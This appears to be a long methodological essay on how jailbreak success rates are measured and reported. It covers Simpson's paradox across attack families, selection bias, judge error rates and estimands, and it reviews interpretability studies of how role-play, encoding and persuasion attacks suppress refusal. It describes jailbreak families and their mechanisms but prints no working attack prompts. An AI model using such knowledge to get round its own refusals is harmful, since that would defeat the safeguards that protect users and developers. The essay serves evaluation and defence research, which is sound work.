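The reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) uses the name Yule's association paradox for cases like the table above, where an association appears in the total but not within the groups. Neither involves a contradiction. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) notes that the statistician Edward Simpson, who described the effect in 1951, didn't consider it a paradox.

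The best-known real example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The six largest departments together admitted 30.35% of female applicants, 14.17 points below the rate for men, yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. The usual explanation is that women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) divides the gap into +14.51 points from the numbers of applicants and −28.68 points from the numbers admitted. These figures add up to the right total, but they aren't the within-group and composition parts, because the number of applicants to a department affects both its admission rate and its weight. A breakdown can therefore add up to the full gap without showing how much of it is due to composition.

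In the length example, the family is a *confounder* because it influences both how long a prompt is and how often the model refuses it. Stratifying, or comparing long with short prompts within each family, recovers the true difference of 5 points. This works only if the families are defined narrowly enough. If most of the long role-play prompts were one variant and most of the short ones another, the difference between the variants could still be mistaken for an effect of length.

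The decomposition also applies to averages of internal activations. Suppose a researcher subtracts the mean activation of the short prompts from that of the long prompts, hoping to find a "length direction". In this data set, the composition part of the result is 0.6 times the difference between the mean role-play activation and the mean encoding activation. The vector might mainly separate role-play from encoding and still predict length fairly well on similar data. Detectors that compare new prompts with a reference set have a related weakness, so Tehabsim and colleagues recommend auditing the composition of such sets.

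### When the effect differs between families

Composition can matter even without confounding. Suppose the publisher adds a defence to its model and runs the same prompts with and without it. Both runs have the same mix of families, so the composition part is zero. But the defence lowers the success rate by 40 points for role-play and raises it by 5 points for encoding. (A defence that turns every prompt into plain language could do this, if the model couldn't read the cipher by itself.)

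In a data set with 90% role-play and 10% encoding, the average effect is

$$0.9 \times (-40) + 0.1 \times 5 = -35.5 \text{ points}.$$

With 10% role-play and 90% encoding, it is +0.5 points. The sign changes when role-play makes up a ninth of the prompts.

Both averages are correct. In the length example, stratifying gave +5 whatever the mix, so the pooled −19 was a misleading estimate of the effect of length. Here, stratifying gives −40 and +5, and any single number depends on how many attacks of each kind the publisher expects. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability under a stated threat model, which includes a distribution of attack goals and the conditions of the attack. Without a similar stated distribution of families, the question of whether this defence "works on average" has no definite answer.

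Researchers sometimes call this Simpson's paradox as well. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to show less gender bias, then tested them for other biases on a multiple-choice benchmark. Half of its questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown" or similar. The other half give enough information to pick a person. On questions about physical appearance, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 2.98 points overall, but it fell by 14.34 points on the ambiguous questions and rose by 20.25 points on the others. The other two models showed the same pattern on this topic, with smaller losses.

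Paraschou and colleagues connect their findings to Simpson's paradox, and they are right to warn about aggregate figures. But Llama answered the same questions before and after the training, about half of each type, so almost none of the change can come from the mix of questions. The +2.98 is the average of a large gain on one type and a large loss on the other. The training may have made the model more likely to name somebody, which helps if the question contains the answer and hurts if it doesn't. If 90% of the questions had been ambiguous, the same changes would have produced an overall loss of about 11 points.

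For another of the models, Mistral 7B, the mix of questions did change slightly. It failed to answer in the required format on 105 of the 1,576 questions about physical appearance before the training, and on only one afterwards. The published accuracies match a calculation that leaves out these invalid answers. Of the 105, 74 were on questions with enough information and 31 on ambiguous ones, so the accuracy before training gave slightly too much weight to the ambiguous questions, which the model then answered more accurately. Applying Kitagawa's decomposition to the reported gain of 6.45 points gives +6.80 from changes within the two types of question and −0.35 from composition. The correction is small here, but dropping invalid answers is a step that is easy to overlook, and it could cause a larger problem in a jailbreak study that drops garbled replies, since some attack families produce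 many more of them than others.

Opposing effects can also cancel out almost exactly. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) examines how shrinking a model by storing its numbers less precisely affects stereotyping. With one compression method, the preference for stereotypical answers rose by about 6 points for men and fell by about 4 points for women, while the overall change was close to zero.

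Such differences are plausible between attack families too. Maple, Yucel and colleagues describe a capability threshold for attacks that a model has to decode. A model below the threshold is too weak to follow the attack, but once a model is above it, the attack succeeds unless safety training covers the encoded form. A developer who makes a model both more capable and better at resisting role-play could therefore lower the success rate of role-play attacks while raising that of encoded attacks.

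The benchmark may already contain effects in opposite directions. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave *fewer* unsafe replies to the altered requests than to the plain ones. The models may have failed to understand some of the prompts or recognised them as attacks, or the judge may have failed to read some of the replies. Maple, Yucel and colleagues can't yet tell which. MLCommons publishes results by attack category only as averages over all eight models, so readers can't see which categories lowered the unsafe share for these three.

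### Keeping only the attacks that worked

Some experiments use only successful attacks, for instance to study what happens inside a model when a jailbreak gets past its refusal. This filter can unbalance a balanced data set, and the resulting mix of attack families differs between models.

Suppose two models each receive the same 100 role-play prompts and 100 encoded prompts. Model A complies with 60 of the role-play prompts and 20 of the encoded ones, while model B complies with 20 and 60. The attack success rate is 40% for both, and keeping only the successful prompts leaves 80 for each model. But role-play prompts make up 75% of A's remaining prompts and only 25% of B's.

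If a detector that doesn't use the model's reply catches 90% of role-play prompts and 30% of encoded prompts, it would catch 75% of the successful attacks on model A and 45% of those on model B. Those numbers correctly describe what the detector would stop in this collection, but they don't show that it is better at detecting attacks on model A, because it treats each prompt the same way for both models.

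Splitting the results by family reduces the selection bias but doesn't remove it, because the two models' successful prompts within a family can still contain different requests. Model A's 60 successful role-play prompts probably include difficult requests that model B refused, while B's 20 may be the easiest ones.

Filtering by success can create a relation between two unrelated features. For example, say the publisher's model reveals an ending whenever the novel is famous *or* the attack is strong. The publisher tries strong and weak attacks on famous and obscure novels, 100 times for each of the four combinations. Only the weak attacks on obscure novels fail. Among the successful attacks, all of the weak ones but only half of the strong ones concern famous novels, so strong attacks seem to go with obscure novels, although the publisher paired them evenly. Statisticians call this selection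 bias or Berkson's paradox.

Researchers may also select base requests by earlier outcomes, as the MLCommons team did. Every request it kept had drawn unsafe replies from at least a sixth of the 12 models used for screening, yet in the benchmark, plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe replies only 1.56% of the time. The eight models tested in the benchmark may be safer than the screening models. But some requests may have passed the screening because of an unusual reply or a judging mistake that didn't happen again. A study that reused its screening replies as its baseline would include those one-off replies and mistakes in its results.

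Early stopping is a less visible kind of selection. Some attack methods keep trying until the judge reports a success, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that this changes which replies exist. Suppose two families have 50 requests each, with a limit of nine tries per request. If one family always succeeds on the first try and the other never does, the saved data will contain 50 replies from the first family and 450 from the second, so the family that never succeeds makes up 90% of the replies. The success rate is 50% if you count requests but 10% if you count replies.

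### When stratifying is the wrong correction

Stratifying fixed the length example, but a breakdown by family is not always more trustworthy than the total. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can avoid statistical mistakes, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) state that in Simpson's paradox the stratifying variable must be a confounder and not a *collider*. A collider is something that both the supposed cause and the outcome influence, like success in the example of the famous novels. Comparing cases that share the same value of a collider can introduce bias where there was none.

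Attack families usually meet this condition if someone assigns them from the prompt alone, before seeing any replies. They may not if annotators read the whole conversation first. Suppose a model receives 100 encoded prompts. Without a defence, it decodes 80 and gives a harmful answer to 40. With the defence, it decodes only 40 and gives a harmful answer to 20, so the attack success rate falls from 40% to 20%.

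Suppose the annotators label a prompt "encoding" only if the reply shows that the model decoded it, and label the rest "other".

| Label given after reading the reply | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Other | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 60 (0%) |
| All | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The defence caused the 20-point drop, even though the stratified result shows no effect in either group and the whole drop appears as a change in composition. The defence changes which label a prompt gets, so stratifying by label hides its effect. Du and colleagues mention the general problem, post-treatment bias, which can arise when researchers adjust for something that the treatment itself has altered. The pooled result is the right one here.

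This can happen even if the labels are accurate and come from the prompts alone. Suppose a red team takes a training course and afterwards succeeds more often, mainly because its members have switched to more effective families. Comparing success rates within each family would leave out most of the course's benefit, because it measures only whether the members became better at using the families they already knew. Someone deciding whether to pay for the course would want to know the overall change in success rate.

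Researchers can also diagnose Simpson's paradox where it doesn't exist. Du and colleagues gave language models real data on Dutch research grants, in which men and women had different raw success rates. All the models they tested attributed the difference to either gender bias or Simpson's paradox. According to Du and colleagues, both answers were wrong, because women weren't applying disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, and no discipline showed statistical evidence of bias once they corrected for the number of comparisons. A researcher who sees a pooled difference shrink or flip in a few small attack families should likewise check whether the mix of families differs between the groups and whether the family rates are precise enough to support the diagnosis.

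### Reversals in published jailbreak studies

A limited search found no published jailbreak study in which a different mix of families reversed the result, but this is only weak evidence that such reversals are rare. They can't occur when two models answer the same prompts and the researchers score every reply, which is a common design. They are more likely when researchers compare different sets of prompts, such as long with short ones or successful with failed ones. A reader would need the counts and rates for every family in both groups to find a reversal there.

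The reversals that researchers have documented come from other parts of the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues tested every method on the same 50 requests, so the mix of requests was equal. On the model Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a method based on nested fiction by 32 percentage points. But the rewriting method could generate up to 25 replies per request, while the fiction method generated one. Nguyen and colleagues then limited both to at most five replies, and reduced the rewriting method from five searches to one. The rewriting method then trailed by 50 points. Because they changed the number of searches and replies together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

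Changing the judge also changed the ranking of the methods. Across all three models, the judge model that followed the scoring instructions of Souly and colleagues ranked persuasion first, with 79 successes in 150, and translation last. A classifier trained on human preferences ranked translation first, with 94 successes, and counted only 10 for persuasion. For the fiction method, the judge model counted 56 successes and the classifier counted none.

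Stratifying by family wouldn't remove this kind of error, because the judge can be wrong to a different degree in each family. If a judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, then a true success rate of $\alpha$ produces an expected measured rate of

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two equally safe models, each with a true success rate of 50%. Their hypothetical judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen, for instance, if the judge caught 76% of the first model's real successes and wrongly counted 16% of its failures as successes, with rates of 90% and 30% for the second. If all the prompts came from a single family, the 14-point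 gap would appear entirely in the within-family part of the decomposition.

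## Three views of what a jailbreak experiment should report

A breakdown by family can reveal a change in the mix of attacks, but it can't correct a judge's mistakes, as the example of the two equally safe models showed. Researchers therefore have to decide what quantity to report as well as how to divide it up. Many benchmarks lead with a single pooled rate. The argument for reporting each family separately is based on what an attacker can do. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that neither pooled nor separate rates mean much until the study states what it is trying to estimate. These views overlap in practice. MLCommons, for instance, publishes both a pooled rate and averages by attack category.

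### One rate, fixed in advance

The more results a study produces, the more chances its authors have to pick a convenient one. Say a team tests a model on ten families with 20 prompts each, and the true success rate is 10% in every family. In about three out of four such studies, at least one family will have a success rate of 20% or more by chance. In almost as many, at least one family will have no successes. A team could report the first result to criticise the model or the second to praise it. The pooled rate over all 200 prompts would usually fall between 6% and 14%.

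Pooling gives this protection only if the team chooses the prompts, the families and the judge before it sees any results. Beyer and colleagues found papers that had used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger data sets, and they say many papers explain the selection poorly or not at all. They also note that most papers report an attack at a single setting, usually the one with the highest success rate achievable within the available resources.

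MLCommons used rules to make more of these choices. Maple, Yucel and colleagues ranked the eligible open-weight models by downloads over the previous month and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes, so nobody could choose models based on their results. The team also disclosed where it had to depart from its plan.

A single number also makes it possible to rank models. If one model resists role-play better and another resists encoding better, a buyer with a table of family rates must decide how much each family matters before choosing between them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues keep the attack success rate because it is widely used, easy to interpret and comparable with earlier work, though they know it can shift with the attack's settings, the randomness of the model's replies and the judge. They also grade each model by dividing its unsafe share by that of a fixed reference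 model. A model whose unsafe share is at most half the reference's gets "Very Good", and one whose share is at least three times the reference's gets "Poor". Only "Excellent" depends on an absolute limit, an unsafe share of 0.1%.

Pooling also gives a more precise estimate because it uses all the data. The 150 attempts in the earlier example gave a 95% interval of 42% to 58%. If they came from five families of 30 attempts each, a family with 15 successes would have an interval of 31% to 69%.

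Beyer and colleagues mostly criticise current practice, but they also give practical reasons for it. Attacks take a lot of computation. One widely used search method needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) for each request at its default settings. Small data sets let university groups test ideas quickly, and 50 requests can be enough if the effect is large. A small set can also work if it is carefully chosen. In one study, 100 selected questions gave a reliable estimate of a model's score on a knowledge test with over 15,000. Language may be too ambiguous for any judging rule to cover every case, and they call automated judges "the only practical and scalable approach available". They also note that image generation advanced quickly although its standard metrics disagreed with human perception.

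Most of this defends small data sets and imperfect judges rather than pooling itself. It still matters to the choice, because a team that can run only 150 attempts can pool them for one usable estimate or split them for five vague ones. The comparison with image generation seems weaker. Anyone can tell by looking whether a generated image is better than last year's, but somebody has to try a particular attack to find out that a defence fails against it.

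### When the attacker chooses the family

An attacker can use the families in different proportions from the data set. Imagine two models tested on the same ten families, with the same number of prompts in each. Model A complies with 2% of the prompts in nine families and 60% in the tenth. Model B complies with 10% in every family.

| What the attacker does | Success on model A | Success on model B |
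|---|---|---|
| Picks a family at random | 7.8% | 10% |
| Always uses the best family | 60% | 10% |
| Tries one prompt from every family | about 67% | about 65% |

The top row is the pooled rate, and by that measure A is slightly safer. For an attacker who knows A's weak spot, A is six times easier to break than B. For one who tries everything, the two models hardly differ. (The last row assumes that the ten tries are independent, which gives $1 - 0.98^9 \times 0.4$ for A and $1 - 0.9^{10}$ for B.)

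Attackers can often choose which attack to use. They can read papers, copy prompts from each other or switch families until something works, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it without limit. In the MLCommons benchmark, the unsafe share under attack was 18.65% overall but 35.7% for role-play and templates, so an attacker who used only that category would have succeeded almost twice as often as the average suggests. An attacker who used the best category for each model would do at least as well, and probably better, because the 35.7% is an average over eight models and another category may have worked better on some of them.

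Family rates are also more useful to a developer deciding what to fix. A reader can calculate the pooled rate from the family rates and counts, but can't recover the family rates from the pooled rate.

The argument also applies within families. A family's rate is an average over methods, and a method's rate is an average over prompts, and the attacker can choose among those too. By the same logic, a study should report only the most successful prompt it found, which depends heavily on how hard the researchers looked. Choosing the highest of several noisy rates also exaggerates the true rate, as in the ten-family study above, where the "weakest" family was no weaker than the others.

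Some attackers don't choose well, either. If the publisher wants to know how many endings its readers will extract next month, it should weight each family by how often readers use it. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about topics. Comparing success rates for crime and adult content is reasonable if both sets of requests come from real use. If researchers wrote the requests themselves, those on one topic may be a much harder test than those on the other.

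### What the rate is supposed to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues start from a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures are beyond dispute as a description of the patients in the trial. Saying that the treatment works better in general requires an inference to other patients. Calling it "superior" also requires a judgement that three-year survival is the right thing to measure, when side effects and cost might matter too. Researchers make the same inference and judgement when they compare two jailbreak success rates and conclude that one attack is more effective or one model is safer.

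The quantity that researchers want to know about the wider population is the *estimand*, and the published rate is an estimate of it. To pin it down, Chouldechova and colleagues want each study to state a threat model with three parts:

- a distribution of goals, meaning which base requests an attacker might make and how often;
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, resources and method;
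- the success criterion, meaning exactly which replies count as harmful.

The criterion is an ideal, such as the verdict of an expert who applies the developer's policy without error, and the experiment's judge only approximates it. The study also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same request into one result.

Two rates can then be compared if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two estimands are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this test no matter how many patients it enrolled. *Measurement validity* means that the published rates accurately measure the estimands. Accurate measurement alone doesn't make a result meaningful, since a study could define a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly.

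### Different numbers of tries

The earlier comparison of two methods, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, fails on coherence. The first rate estimates how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the second estimates how often a single reply does. The method with 0.31 produced 500 prompts for each request during its search, but the paper tested only the last one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would try 392 of the 500 and count a request as a success if any of them worked. They don't report this test, so the method with 0.89 may still be the better one.

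The effect of extra tries depends on how successes are spread across requests as well as on the average success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 requests and drew 49 replies to each under each of 49 sampling settings. On one of the models, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries varied much more. At one extreme, a model could always answer 20 of the 100 requests and never answer the other 80, which would make both rates 20%. At the other, it could answer each request one time in five, so that a single reply would still succeed 20% of the time but almost every request would succeed at least once in 49 tries. Two attack families with equal single-try rates can therefore have very different success rates in a study that allows many tries.

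Extra tries can also make an attack look more effective than sending the request unaltered. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods and counted a request as a success if any of about 50 tries worked, but they tried each unaltered request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time, while the best method reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to that model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but many of the methods may have done no better than sending the unaltered request 50 times.

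The 0.83 doesn't measure how unsafe Llama 2 is. Chouldechova and colleagues themselves object that many of the 160 requests aren't harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They think answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly in seven, and clearly not in two. Chu and colleagues had presented success rates above 0.80 for this topic on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a failure of the policy.

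Papers don't agree on what to call the different rates. "Top-1" can mean the share of requests for which at least one attack works, or the success rate of the best attack. If the requests ask the publisher's model for the endings of four novels, and one prompt template works only for novels A and B while another works only for C and D, the rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

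This framework leaves open whether to pool results or split them by family. The goal distribution covers base requests, while families are part of the conditions, and each row of the table for models A and B is a different estimand. A researcher can report any of these estimands, as long as they specify which attacker they mean.

Applying the two requirements strictly would mean setting aside many published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code, and that nobody can correct the problem afterwards without very detailed logs. But a red team that only wants to show that a model *can* produce a certain harmful reply needs one example and no population. The procedures don't have to be identical either. To measure toxic speech in Canada, researchers would need one definition but separate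 tests in English and French. Similarly, a study could judge encoded replies and role-play replies by different procedures if both apply the same definition of success.

### How judge errors turn into differences

Two studies can agree on the estimand and still get a false difference from the judge. Rearranging the earlier formula for the expected measured rate gives

$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times\alpha,$$

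where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. In the example of the two equally safe models, which measured 46% and 60%, the judge was right 80% of the time on both, so a paper that reported only its accuracy would give no hint of the problem.

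Beyer and colleagues found a real case in results that Guan and colleagues published in 2024. An automated judge rated 87.5% of the replies from OpenAI's o1 as safe, compared with 78.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful prompts. A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers put the two models at 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underrated Claude by 11 points and o1 by 4.5. (Beyer and colleagues read the automated figures off a chart, so they are approximate.)

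Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of models as well as of methods. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack whose success rate, as scored by a rule-based judge, was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT-based judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

A judge's errors can also depend on the attack. Some methods add random-looking strings of characters, which may confuse a model into giving replies that have little to do with the request but that the judge labels harmful. The experiment then counts these errors as successes for the method.

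If a judge has the same error rates on every model, the expected order of the models stays correct as long as TPR is larger than FPR. The gaps between models shrink by the factor TPR − FPR, and the ratios also change, which affects grades based on them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues expect their comparison with a reference model to absorb some of the error that all models share. Suppose a judge recognises 84% of real successes and wrongly accepts 10% of failures. A model with a true unsafe share of 5% would be measured at 13.7%, and a reference model with 20% at 24.8%. The comparison absorbs some of the error, but the true ratio of 0.25, well within "Very Good", still becomes a measured ratio of 0.55, which earns only "Good".

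Beyer and colleagues also warn that if one positive verdict is enough to count a request as a success, every extra try adds another chance of a false positive. With a false positive rate of 3.9% and independent errors, at least one of 50 failed replies to a request would be judged a success 86% of the time. Errors are probably correlated across similar replies, so the true figure would be lower, but some of the 0.83 from plain resampling could still be false successes. Chouldechova and colleagues assume a perfect judge in that part of their argument.

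### Six judges on the same replies

That 3.9% is the lowest false positive rate in a recent comparison of judges. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. The first set has 400 replies from four models to five attack methods. The second has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight methods, excluding refusals, and people had labelled 73 of these as successes.

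The judges work in different ways:

- HarmBench is a classifier trained for the task.
- JailbreakBench asks a language model for a single verdict.
- JailbreakRadar asks for three criteria and requires all of them.
- StrongREJECT, the method of Souly and colleagues, checks for a refusal and then rates the quality of the answer.
- JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.
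- JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the reply before judging them.

All except HarmBench ran on the same underlying language model, so most of the differences should come from the judging procedure.

JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the replies in the first collection and 95.2% in the second. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The first collection might have favoured JADES because the same team created both, but JADES also came first on the second collection, which JailMeter's developers made.

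JailbreakBench was right on 85.5% of the second collection, but it recognised only about 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly accepted about 30 of the 257 failures, or 11.7%. JADES recognised 67 and wrongly accepted 10. These counts are worked out from the percentages that Mu reports. JailbreakBench would still give an overall success rate of 25.8%, less than four points above the human figure of 22.1%, because its two kinds of error partly cancel.

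The errors wouldn't cancel in every family. With these error rates, a family with a true success rate of 5% would have a measured rate of about 15%, and one with a true rate of 50% would have a measured rate of about 44%. The 45-point gap between them would shrink to 29 points. So a judge can make families look more similar than they are even if its error rates are the same for all of them.

It is harder to say whether judges do treat all attack families alike. Mu set out to check how consistent the six judges are across families, but the paper gives error rates only for each collection as a whole. The second collection would also be too small for firm results by method, since its 73 successes average about nine for each of the eight methods. If a judge recognised eight out of nine, the 95% interval for its true positive rate would run from 52% to almost 100%.

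The best evidence of variation between attacks comes from Beyer and colleagues, who ran ten attack methods on 25 models and had two judges assess about 5.3 million replies. The attack success rates based on the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points, depending on the method. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was more accurate. The team also counted every intermediate prompt as a try, so part of the variation may reflect how many tries each method had rather than what its replies looked like.

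MLCommons measured its judge's errors on 859 labelled replies. Maple, Yucel and colleagues disclose that none of these replies came from two attacks the team added later, so the judge's error rate on those attacks is unknown.

### Where the views part

The choice between these views depends partly on what happens inside a model. If role-play and encoding both work by weakening the same internal refusal signal, a researcher who studies that signal can combine the two families and lose little information. But if encoded prompts work because the model never detects that the request is harmful, while role-play prompts work even though the model detects it, an average over both families will not accurately describe either one.

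It also depends on how evenly a defence works across families. If it lowers the success rate by a similar amount in every family, the pooled change is a fair summary, even when the mix of attacks changes. If it works on only some families, the pooled improvement will disappear if attackers switch to the others.

A researcher may be sure that attack families differ and still doubt that anyone can weight and estimate the results for each family well enough to publish them. For this reason, MLCommons withholds individual models' results by attack category. Maple, Yucel and colleagues accept that results this sensitive need margins of error. But their judge gives only a yes or no, with no measure of confidence, so any margin would cover sampling variation and leave out the judge's mistakes. The same judge produced the overall grade that MLCommons publishes for each model. Pooling the results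 gives that grade a larger sample but doesn't make the judge more accurate.

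## Whether attack families defeat refusal in the same way

A judge records a successful attack whether the model failed to detect the harm in a request or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers have to look at the model's internal activations to tell these two cases apart.

### The evidence for a shared mechanism

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and found a refusal direction in each. This direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding it to the activations on harmless requests made the models refuse them. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers removed the direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests.

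The study covers many models but only one kind of attack, character strings generated by search. These strings weaken the refusal signal, measured along a direction computed from plain requests, but the study does not show whether role-play or a cipher would do the same.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared many more attacks. They applied 25 methods to 352 harmful requests on four chat models and computed a "jailbreak vector" for each method that worked well. If $a_{ij}$ is the activation for request $i$ after method $j$ has altered it, and $b_i$ is the activation for the plain request, the vector is the average change:

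$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} (a_{ij} - b_i),$$

where $D$ is the set of requests. They then took 20 successful prompts from each method and subtracted the vectors, one at a time, from the model's activations while it processed the prompt and wrote its reply. If two methods have nothing in common inside the model, the vector from one shouldn't stop the other.

The vectors usually stopped the jailbreaks. The success rate was 100% before the change, because the team had picked only successful prompts. Averaged over all the methods, it fell to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. A random vector of the same length lowered it only to 57 to 71%, so noise explains part of the drop but not most of it. Even the vector computed from search-generated strings, which make no sense to people, stopped every successful prompt in the three models where the team could test it.

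Each method had the same number of prompts, so no single method dominated the average, but several of the methods are similar. Of the 13 in the main test on the two Vicuna models, three give the model a persona, at least three are instructions about the style of the reply, and none is a cipher. The team left out two encoding methods from its initial collection and then kept only methods that worked well. The evidence for a shared mechanism therefore comes mostly from attacks written in readable English.

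Ball and colleagues also found that the vectors point in similar directions. Their cosine similarities, which are 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles, were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This looks like further evidence, but some similarity follows from how the team built the vectors. Each one is the average for an attack minus the average for the same plain requests. Suppose two attacks are unrelated, so that their average activations $u_j$ and $u_k$ and the average for plain requests $u_0$, all measured from a common centre, have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Then

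$$\cos(u_j - u_0,\; u_k - u_0) = \frac{|u_0|^2}{\sqrt{2}\,|u_0| \times \sqrt{2}\,|u_0|} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Unrelated attacks could give a similarity of about 0.5 as well.

A similar point applies to the main result. Subtracting any of these vectors moves the activations back towards those of plain harmful requests, which the model refuses. That could restore refusal however the attack got around it. The random vector controls for noise but not for this possibility. I think the experiment shows that, at least in these models, subtracting the same vector can restore refusal after different successful attacks. It is much weaker evidence that the attacks defeat refusal in the same way.

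They also tested one possible explanation, that attacks work by making the model represent a request as less harmful. In most of the models, effective attacks lowered the similarity between a prompt's activations and those of harmful requests, but the size of the drop didn't predict how often an attack succeeded. The team measured harmfulness mainly at the end of the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction, so a drop there could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or only that it is no longer about to refuse.

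### Probes that fail on unfamiliar methods

If a single internal feature decided whether any attack succeeds, a classifier that had found the feature should also work on attacks it has never seen. Kirch and colleagues tested this with probes. Their simplest probe takes the activations $x$ at the last token of the prompt, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of success:

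$$\hat{y} = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + w_0).$$

They also trained two kinds of small neural network, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum can't. An automated judge labeled the prompts, and half of those in each data set were successful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

On new prompts from familiar methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Accuracy on the held-out method averaged less than 70% in most cases and was often worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral-8B, whose probes transferred consistently better. The team concludes that different methods exploit different features of the prompt.

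Another possible explanation is the composition of the data. Suppose one method succeeds on 60% of 300 requests and another on 4%. That gives 192 successes, 180 of them from the stronger method. To balance the data, the researchers draw 192 of the 408 failures at random, and about 136 of these come from the weaker method. A probe that only detects which method produced a prompt, and predicts success for the stronger one and failure for the weaker one, would be right 82% of the time. It would have no basis for predicting whether a third method succeeds, even if all three worked by weakening the same signal.

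This problem arises only if successes and failures were balanced over all methods together. Success rates varied a lot in this collection. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the median method succeeded 10% of the time and the best more than 60%. Balancing them *within* each method would remove the problem, because the method would then not help predict success.

The held-out tests can also be small. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best method succeeded on about 42 of 300 requests (14%), and the other nine had fewer successes. However, transfer was poor even though the team held out single methods rather than whole families. Close relatives of the held-out method could remain in the training data, which should have made transfer easier.

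Another result from the same paper fits a shared mechanism better. When the team used the probes to adjust the models' activations, the models refused harmful requests more often. These requests had no attack applied, so at least part of what the probes had learned wasn't specific to any attack.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked directly for the two reasons for failure. In three chat models, they compared the last token of the user's instruction with a slightly later position in the prompt, after the standard markers that signal the start of the model's reply.

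At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. A few tokens later, they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. So activations seem to depend mostly on harmfulness at the first position and mostly on refusal at the second. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction at each position.

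To check that the directions differ, they added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests the right answer is "No", which is also a typical way to start a refusal. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". If the two directions represented the same thing, they should have had the same effect.

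The team could then ask how different attacks affect each signal. For every layer, they measured whether a prompt's activations at the end of the instruction were closer to the average harmful request or to the average harmless one, and they averaged the result over the layers. Here is the share of successful attack prompts that still came out as harmful:

| Model | Search-generated strings | Persuasion | Templates |
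|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

On the two Llama models, persuasion often made harmful requests look harmless, while the other two attacks left most of them recognisable as harmful. On Qwen2, templates were the attack that most often made harmful requests look harmless. The families therefore differ in this data, but how they differ depends on the model. The exact shares also depend on a cutoff. Zhao and colleagues set it at zero, where a prompt is equally close to both averages, and they acknowledge that the best value may be different.

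### Three attacks, three patterns

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the same two signals for three attack methods, one from each of what they consider the major families. Persona framing gives the model a character to play. Semantic rewriting has another model reword the request. Code obfuscation hides the request in a programming task. The pattern for successful prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, near the end of the network, was different each time:

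| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
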